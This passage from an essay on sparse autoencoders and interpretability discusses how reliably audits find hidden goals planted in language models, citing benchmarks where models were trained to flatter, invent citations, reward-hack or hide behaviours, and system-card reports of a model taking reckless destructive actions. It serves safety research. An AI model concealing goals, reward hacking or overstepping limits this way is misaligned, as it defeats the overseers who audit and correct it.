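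We therefore need to measure the miss rate, but we can't do that on networks whose goals we don't know. Researchers instead plant goals in networks and count how many a search finds. They need many planted cases to establish a low miss rate. A search that misses 5 per cent of goals would still find all the goals in 59 independent cases just under 5 per cent of the time, so ruling out a miss rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence takes a perfect score on at least 59 cases.

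### Planted goals

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model with a planted objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that an audit can succeed, but one failure in four tries is compatible with any miss rate from under 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. The teams also had various tools, so the result doesn't measure how often audits using SAEs alone would miss an objective.

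Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or arguing against AI regulation when someone brings up specific legislation. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used one of two kinds of training to make each model less likely to admit to its behaviour, which gave 56 models.

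The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the model with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, it succeeded in 58 per cent. That tool has another model write many text fragments for the audited model to continue, and it doesn't require access to activations. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

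If we treat every failure as a miss, a search that found nothing would lower a 10 per cent probability to 4.5 per cent with the best tool and to 6.7 per cent with conversation alone. Even these figures overstate how much such a search would tell us, because the investigator always makes ten guesses and so never reports that a model is clean. A real auditor would have to work out which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

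The SAE did help in one case. When the investigator could only talk to one of the models, it discovered the model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, because latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. But other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes.

A search can also fail when the dictionary contains a useful latent. In one case, the behaviour was writing code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The investigator saw SAE latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. A miss rate therefore measures the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the latents.

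The choice of text also affects what an investigator can find. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that use activations helped the investigator find it. The SAE tool showed latents from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered the behaviour.

The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3 per cent on the easiest kind of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind best resembles a future frontier model. They add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. A developer therefore can't assume that a miss rate from this benchmark will hold for a new model.

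Even a perfect score on all 56 models would be three short of the 59 cases needed above. The 56 models also aren't independent, because each behaviour appears in four of them. If we count each behaviour once, a perfect score on all 14 would rule out only miss rates above about 19 per cent.

### Probes for known properties

We can measure misses more directly when we know what to look for. Researchers label texts by whether they have some property, train an ordinary linear probe to detect it from activations, and check whether a probe trained on SAE latents does as well. If the ordinary probe succeeds and the SAE probe fails, the activations contained information that the SAE probe couldn't recover from the latents.

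Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran this comparison on 113 tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. In one task, the probe had to tell from a name whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on a validation set, then measured its accuracy on new examples. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added.

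With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Adding them also did not improve average performance when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising during the project until the researchers found a stronger baseline.

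Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, which is closer to the properties that matter for safety. They trained the probes on one set of requests and tested them on differently worded requests from other sources. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on the new requests. The best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new requests. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

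A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that some of the useful information was in the reconstruction error. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain more generally in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that an SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction can't contain any information that the activation lacks, and usually contains less.

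The lack of a single harmful-intent latent in this SAE is poor evidence that the model can't recognize a harmful request. Smith and colleagues don't rule out that the model has no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe combines many other concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE may have failed to learn it. In either case, the model's activations contain enough information to recognize a harmful request.

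Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still good for discovering concepts nobody has specified in advance. For example, Smith and colleagues found through SAE latents that their harmful and harmless examples had accidental formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They then removed these differences.

This division of labour leaves no direct way to calculate a miss rate for hidden goals that nobody suspects. A researcher can calculate a probe's miss rate on examples held back from training, but those examples must be labelled, and nobody has labelled examples of a goal that nobody has thought of. An SAE may reveal such a goal without labelled examples, but calculating its miss rate would require a list of the unsuspected goals, which doesn't exist. Researchers can use goals they have planted in a network instead, but the value of this test depends on how closely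 the planted goals resemble real ones.

### Feature evidence in system cards

A system card describes a new model and the tests its developer has run on it. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it "experimented with" SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Anthropic makes the modest claim that these are "practical tools for investigating model behavior".

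Anthropic used SAE latents more systematically on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It then used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each latent would change the output, and identified the latents with the largest estimated effects. The labels of these latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

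Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". The claim about awareness is that something is present in the model, so an incomplete dictionary doesn't undermine it. If the claim relies on latents, it depends on whether their labels are right and whether changing them changes what the model does. "Aware" is also a stronger word than "represents", and a latent for wrongdoing could be active just because the text describes something people usually consider wrong.

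Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". A developer can base such a claim of absence on many kinds of test. If some of the evidence is that certain latents stayed inactive, the strength of that evidence depends on the latents' miss rate.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes similar criticisms of an earlier card. It praises the card's honesty about its limits but finds some verdicts "more confident than the methods warrant", partly because many of the evaluators are models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

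### One source of evidence among several

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that researchers shouldn't expect interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards, by which he tentatively means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now thinks interpretability has flaws as serious as those of behavioural tests. He used to accept a simple argument for expecting such reliability, which didn't account for interpretability's flaws: a deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but it would have more trouble faking its internal calculations, so we should look inside.

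Some of these flaws were described above, namely that tools miss things and that there is no list of true features to check them against. Nanda adds that networks seem to contain a long tail of messy special-purpose rules as well as cleaner mechanisms. He asks whether we would need to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a network before we could say that it contains no mechanism for deception. He is more optimistic that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but thinks we would learn little from a failure to show this. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking.

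A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested a way to avoid having to prove a negative. If we understood 99.9 per cent of a model, we could run only that part, and nobody would have to search the remaining 0.1 per cent for anything hidden there. But another commenter estimated that existing explanations account for at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts of a model they try to explain.

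Nanda objected that a reconstruction can also contain things we don't understand. The exact strengths of its latents may carry information missing from their labels, as in the onion networks, where strength encodes an item's place in a sequence. Running a model on its reconstructions would then remove the error but keep this unexplained information.

Nanda still wants researchers to use interpretability as one layer in a set of imperfect defences. Adding a layer helps if it catches hidden goals that the others miss. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of hidden goals and a search of latents misses 60 per cent. If the probability that a network has a hidden goal is 10 per cent before testing, it falls to 2.2 per cent when behavioural tests find nothing. If the two methods fail independently, together they miss 12 per cent of hidden goals, and the probability falls to 1.3 per cent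 when neither finds anything. If the latent search misses every goal that the behavioural tests miss, the probability stays at 2.2 per cent.

*AuditBench* gives some evidence that tools fail on different cases. Besides the SAE and other tools, the investigator could read transcripts that another auditing program had collected. With the transcripts, it found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for conversation alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for conversation alone. The transcripts seem to have distracted it, since in runs where it read their summaries, it asked the model questions only about a third as often. To benefit from both transcripts and conversation, auditors may need to use them separately and combine the results, instead of giving one investigator every tool at once.

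Another commenter suggested that such experiments may understate the value of examining activations. Companies train their products to seem friendly much more heavily than researchers train test models to. This training may make a commercial model's self-descriptions less informative than a test model's, without reducing the information in its activations as much. The 56 models can't settle this, because Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned each one on a single narrow behaviour.

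## When does an idealization stop describing the network's real structure?

An auditor who uses latents only to choose questions to ask a model can work with a dictionary that misdescribes the model, as long as enough of the questions are useful. A researcher who says that a model has a feature for AI regulation makes a stronger claim, which is false if nothing in the model corresponds to that feature. Realists about features think such claims can correctly describe a network's structure. Instrumentalists treat features as tools for predicting and changing a network's behaviour, whether or not the features correspond to anything in it.

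Someone can also be a realist about one kind of feature and an instrumentalist about another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions in activation space, SAE latents, and the nodes of a circuit. A network might really use a direction that no SAE latent matches.

### Interventions that work

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit to explain what they could see. They don't assume that features are directions, so a reader could accept their realism about features and still reject the claim that features are linear.

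The main evidence for realism about features is that changing them has the expected effects. Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge when researchers amplified one latent, and a small chat model stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed one direction. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes such experiments as a way to test whether a concept is in the model or only in the researcher's tool. If features were fictions, these results would be a remarkable coincidence. Philosophers use the same reasoning, called the no-miracles argument, to defend scientific theories in general.

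However, steering can succeed even when a researcher has found the wrong direction. Suppose later layers read refusal along d = (1, 0) and ignore the second number, but a researcher has found u = (0.5, 0.87), which is 60 degrees away. Pushing the activation 2 units along u moves it 1 unit along d, so it has the same effect as pushing it 1 unit along d. Removing the direction is a stricter test. If the activation is (1, 0) and we remove its component along u, we are left with (0.75, −0.43), which still has three-quarters of the refusal signal.

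A model can also predict well without describing its target. Saatsi gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions impressively using circles upon circles that don't exist. He thinks realists should look for a less specific truth that explains a model's success. In his toy example, a model represents a system as four points, each connected to three others, but the real system has six, each also connected to three others. If the laws of nature make the system's behaviour depend only on the number of connections per point, the model predicts it correctly despite having the wrong number of points.

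The same reasoning applies to two dictionaries that describe the same plane with different directions. A realist can believe that the plane is real without believing that any of the directions are.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard than matching behaviour. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it gives the right intermediate activations at each layer, over some range of inputs. The range matters because a local replacement model meets this standard perfectly on a single prompt because of its error nodes.

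Philosophers have begun to rely on the view that features are real. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a language model has conceptual understanding when it forms features as directions. This argument would be hard to maintain if the directions were only a convenient fiction.

### Do linear interfaces force linear features?

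Realists would have a better argument if a network had no choice but to represent features linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this is true of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They make four assumptions about the architecture:

- Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
- Attention heads pass information between positions through a linear map.
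- The same weights apply at every position.
- A linear map turns the final activation into scores for the next token.

They conclude that any feature read through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. Suppose that a fixed weighted sum of the map's outputs gives the feature's value in every context. Since the map is linear, the activation's dot product with some fixed vector w also gives that value. For a given feature value, the context can therefore change the activation only in directions orthogonal to w.

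The proof assumes that a linear map can recover the feature's value in every context, so the theorem can't show that a network's features meet this condition. It also doesn't show that activations are sums of feature directions. If w is (1, 0), we can split the activation (1, 5) into (1, 0) + (0, 5) or into (1, 2) + (0, 3). In both cases, the first part carries the feature's whole value and the second part carries none of it. Saurez and colleagues call the split unique, but it is unique only if we require the first part to lie along w. In Garg and colleagues' terms, the theorem is about linear accessibility, not linear representation.

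A network can also use properties that no linear map can compute. Suppose the activation is (a, b), where a and b are each 0 or 1, and a later layer's output depends on whether exactly one of them is 1. This is true for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No dot product with the activation gives one value for both true cases and a different value for both false cases. But an MLP can compute the property with two neurons, as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

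Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not cover nonlinear steps, such as an attention head's choice of which positions to attend to. They also don't establish when a feature's subspace is a single line. By their bound, a feature with K values needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs only one, but the day of the week could take up to six.

To test the argument, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its final linear map with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95 per cent of new problems right. A linear probe on the same activations got about 20 per cent, and guessing would get about 1 per cent. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the probe succeeded in those runs.

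This experiment is good evidence, at least on one toy task, that a network can use nonlinear representations when the component that reads them is nonlinear. Every MLP in an ordinary transformer is also such a component. The experiment therefore gives us reason to expect linear features just before the output, but to doubt that all features in the middle layers are linear.

Their other experiments are closer to ordinary language. In Llama 3 8B, they used the model's activations for country names to classify indirect descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". This method correctly classified 83 per cent of descriptions of five countries, but only 52 per cent of sentences expressing six emotions. Each figure is for the attention head that did best on that task, so both overstate how well the method works. The country result still suggests that a country has a similar direction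 whether or not the text names it.

### Some features, or all of them?

Lewis Smith, then working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made the best-known case against strong realism in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He thinks the evidence supports the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some things as directions, but not the strong version, that they represent everything this way.

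If the strong version were true, and people could also understand what every direction meant, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network. Smith doubts that many researchers would defend this view if someone spelled it out, but he argues that some research plans rely on it, such as making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one.

His main objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player might consult a stored statement of how a knight moves, but if applying that statement required another stored statement, the process would never end. At some point, the player must simply be disposed to move the knight correctly, which Dennett calls tacit representation. Smith's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which may rate a move highly because a search through many continuations favoured it. The program then contains a record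 of the rating, but perhaps not of the reason for it.

Goals could be tacit too. Smith points out that an animal's many separate habits can together promote its reproduction, although nothing in the animal represents that aim. If a language model had a goal of this kind, even a perfect dictionary wouldn't contain a latent for it.

Smith also considers a variable that counts how many times a network has repeated some internal step. It could have its own direction and a simple function, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the text. Labeling latents by the texts that activate them would probably make this variable look meaningless to researchers, even though the linear picture would be right.

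These arguments show that a list of features can't be a complete explanation. A feature for Arabic text, for example, doesn't explain whether the network recognizes Arabic from the alphabet alone or from the grammar as well. The arguments are less effective against the linear description of activations, because a network could represent every intermediate result as a direction and store the rules for computing one result from another in its weights. Smith has since gone further, commenting that he should have said the hypothesis was wrong.

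### Real patterns

Dennett also proposed a position between realism and instrumentalism. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, he illustrated it with the Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five "on" squares, called a glider, moves one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where it will be after 400 steps, we could apply the rule to every square of a 200-by-200 grid at each step, which takes 16 million applications. Or we could calculate that the glider will have moved 100 squares diagonally, provided nothing gets in its way. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but Dennett thought they were real because describing the grid in terms of gliders is so much more efficient.

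The philosopher of physics David Wallace uses this idea to argue that both quasiparticles and tigers are real. Neither appears in fundamental physics, but theories that include them explain and predict better than theories that don't. On this view, a feature is real if a description that uses it is shorter and predicts better than its rivals.

For example, suppose a latent for words starting with S is active on 74 of the 1,000 most common words, all of which start with S, but inactive on the other six S words. Naming one word out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so listing the 74 words takes about 740 bits. The rule "words starting with S, except these six" takes 60 bits for the exceptions and perhaps 20 for the rest. Because the rule is much shorter than the list, the latent's activity contains a real pattern.

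But this is a pattern in the SAE. The spelling experiments showed that the network itself treats "short" as a word starting with S even though the latent is off. The better rule therefore depends on what we want to compress and predict. The rule with exceptions is best for the latent's activity, while the rule without exceptions is shorter and more accurate for how the network responds to interventions. The same distinction applies to the latents that researchers found in random networks. Those latents had good descriptions because they compressed patterns in the text, which needn't help us predict what happens when we change an activation.

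Patterns can also matter for some purposes and not others. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, say that understanding an AI system requires knowing the "robust patterns" that underlie its behaviour and are relevant to our goals. They discuss CLIP, an image model that mistook an apple labelled "phone" for a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this makes it easy to predict that other labels will fool the model too.

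*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) applies Dennett's view to language, arguing that grammatical structure can be real in a network even if no built-in circuit corresponds to it. It expresses less optimism that interpretability will cleanly identify which of a network's possible algorithms are "the real ones". Dennett's standard may not select a single description, since two can be equally short and predict equally well.

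### Useful falsehoods

Saatsi quotes the philosopher Roy Sorensen on why idealization seems to favour instrumentalism. Scientists constantly use assumptions they know to be false, which we wouldn't expect if they were after the truth. Saatsi replies that scientists also want problems they can solve and systems they can control, so a realist should expect them to simplify.

Sorensen compares idealizing to a mathematician supposing that there is a largest prime number, which doesn't require believing that there is one. A researcher could likewise suppose that all features are directions and see what follows. Saatsi finds this comparison too crude to explain how different idealizations contribute to successful predictions.

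Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik defend false models on different grounds. Elgin argues that a false model can be true enough for its purpose if it draws attention to something it shares with its target. Potochnik argues that idealizations help people with limited minds grasp causal patterns in a complicated world, and that scientists often have no reason to remove them. Oh and Jin write that philosophers in this tradition disagree about what idealizations are but agree that their value doesn't lie in accuracy. A dictionary could therefore help us understand why a model answers in French even if few of the dictionary's latents match anything in the network. But for both Elgin and Potochnik, a false model must reveal something true, so their position is closer to Dennett's than to pure instrumentalism.

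Oh and Jin consider scientists who train a model on some phenomenon, explain the model, and then draw conclusions about the phenomenon. They argue that the explanation can show how the phenomenon might work (the weak reading), but not how it actually works (the strong reading). They reject the strong reading because researchers check the model's predictions against the world, and the explanation against the model, but never check whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Even the weak reading needs outside support, such as an established theory or the possibility of an experiment. Otherwise, a feature that the model relies on could be an accident of its training data.

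We can adapt the weak reading to networks by treating each latent as a hypothesis about how the network might work. Researchers can test these hypotheses on the network itself, which puts them in a better position than most scientists. A latent that passes can become part of an account of how the network actually works. Instrumentalists could reasonably keep the others as hypotheses, since even a hypothesis that fails most tests can help researchers think of a good experiment.

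### Four tests, one feature at a time

The four tests we used for idealizations in physics also work for features, but applying them to "linear features" as a whole would hide large differences between individual features.

| Feature | Known range | Error vanishes in a stated limit | Corrections keep the parts | Theory explains the success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week, in Mistral 7B and Llama models | Met, for simple questions about days | Partly met | Met | Partly met |
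| Character count, in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Partly met | Untested | Partly met | Partly met |
| Refusal direction, in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Partly met | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| "Starts with S" latent, in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly met, but the theory explains the gaps away |

Of these examples, the idealized picture of weekdays comes closest to describing the network's real structure. Changing the day in early layers changes the model's answer, and the points between days mean little. As an activation approaches one of the seven points, the model's behaviour settles on that day, so there is a limit in which the idealization holds. The idealization only partly passes this test because real activations remain scattered around each point. When researchers replaced the continuous circle with seven spokes, they kept the plane and the order of the days.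 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* also cites work that traces the geometry of features to correlations in the data, which is the beginning of a theory.

The S latent does much worse. Its gaps are hard to predict, larger dictionaries tend to have more of them, and the main correction, a nested dictionary, requires retraining every latent. Sparsity explains why an SAE would learn a latent with gaps without assuming any gaps in the network, much as quantum mechanics explains hydrogen's energy levels without orbits. The evidence that the network itself represents first letters is stronger, because linear probes detect this representation in words that the latent misses.

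For the other two features, the missing results mostly require experiments that nobody has reported. For refusal, researchers would need to test how well the direction works on new kinds of jailbreak. For the character count, they could measure how short a stretch of the curve must be for a single direction to describe it well.

A limit in which the reconstruction error vanishes isn't enough to show that the idealization describes the network's real structure. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an SAE without a sparsity requirement could learn to copy its input. A better limit is one where the features themselves become rarer, as in the toy networks, or their curves become flatter.

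A correction to a dictionary is easiest to assess when it adds something and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin proposes that the same activations encode both which features are present and how they combine. If researchers could model how features combine without changing the latents, that would be some evidence that the latents describe real structure. But joint training, which Claflin also uses, could change the latents, making it harder to tell whether the original ones are still valid after the correction.

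The test of a deeper theory is the furthest from being met. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a mathematical theory of training, called learning mechanics, that could derive the assumptions of interpretability from the training process and the statistics of the data. The paper names four such assumptions:

- Features correspond to directions.
- Features and circuits are located in particular parts of a network.
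- Each is active or relevant on only a small share of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler ones.

The theory would also show where these assumptions fail, but it is still a research programme, and even the formal definition of a feature is an open problem. Existing results are partial. Saurez and colleagues derive a fixed direction only for features that a linear map can read. They cite a 2024 paper by Jiang and colleagues that attributes linear representations to next-token prediction and the way networks are trained.

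A successful theory might give researchers less reason to believe in features, for example by showing that any sparse method would find similar directions in text, whatever the network computes.

### When to stop

A behaviour can depend on a dictionary's reconstruction error even when the dictionary has the right feature direction, so this dependence alone isn't enough reason to stop treating the feature as part of the network. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation extends more than 0.95 along the refusal direction. The true strength is 1, but shrinkage lowers it to 0.9 in the reconstruction. Deleting the error then makes the model comply, even though the dictionary has exactly the right direction. Before rejecting the feature, we should therefore refit the strengths of the active latents and check whether the behaviour still depends on the remaining error. If it does, this dictionary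 can't explain the behaviour, although a dictionary with another direction might.

The rule also misses failures that leave no error, as with the onion representations.

Another possible rule is that an idealization stops describing the network's real structure when correcting it means replacing its parts. A dictionary that covers a circle with 100 directions is a counterexample. We can replace all 100 latents with a single plane and an angle, but the old latents did lie in the right plane. Quasiparticles replaced independent electrons in a similar way. The rule works better when applied to individual claims than to whole dictionaries. In the circle example, we should give up the claim that the network has 100 separate features, but keep the claim that it represents something in that plane.

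A third rule, based on real patterns, is to drop a feature when an equally simple rival predicts the effects of interventions better. But the rival may be better only for some inputs. For example, the SAE trained on conversations described refusal more compactly than the one trained on web text, but it was worse at reconstructing web text. The conversation SAE is therefore the better dictionary for studying refusal, though the web SAE's latents may still describe real structure.

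Finally, we could reject a description when it needs so many exceptions that it no longer saves any bits. For the S latent, that would take about 72 exceptions at 10 bits each. But a network may have learned real exceptions. It might form most English past tenses by a rule and memorize the many irregular ones, such as "went" and "took", separately. A description with a long list of exceptions would then be correct. To tell whether the exceptions are real, we have to check whether the network processes them differently. Removing the direction for the regular rule should disrupt "walked" but not "went", whereas removing the direction for S should affect "short" as much as "snake".
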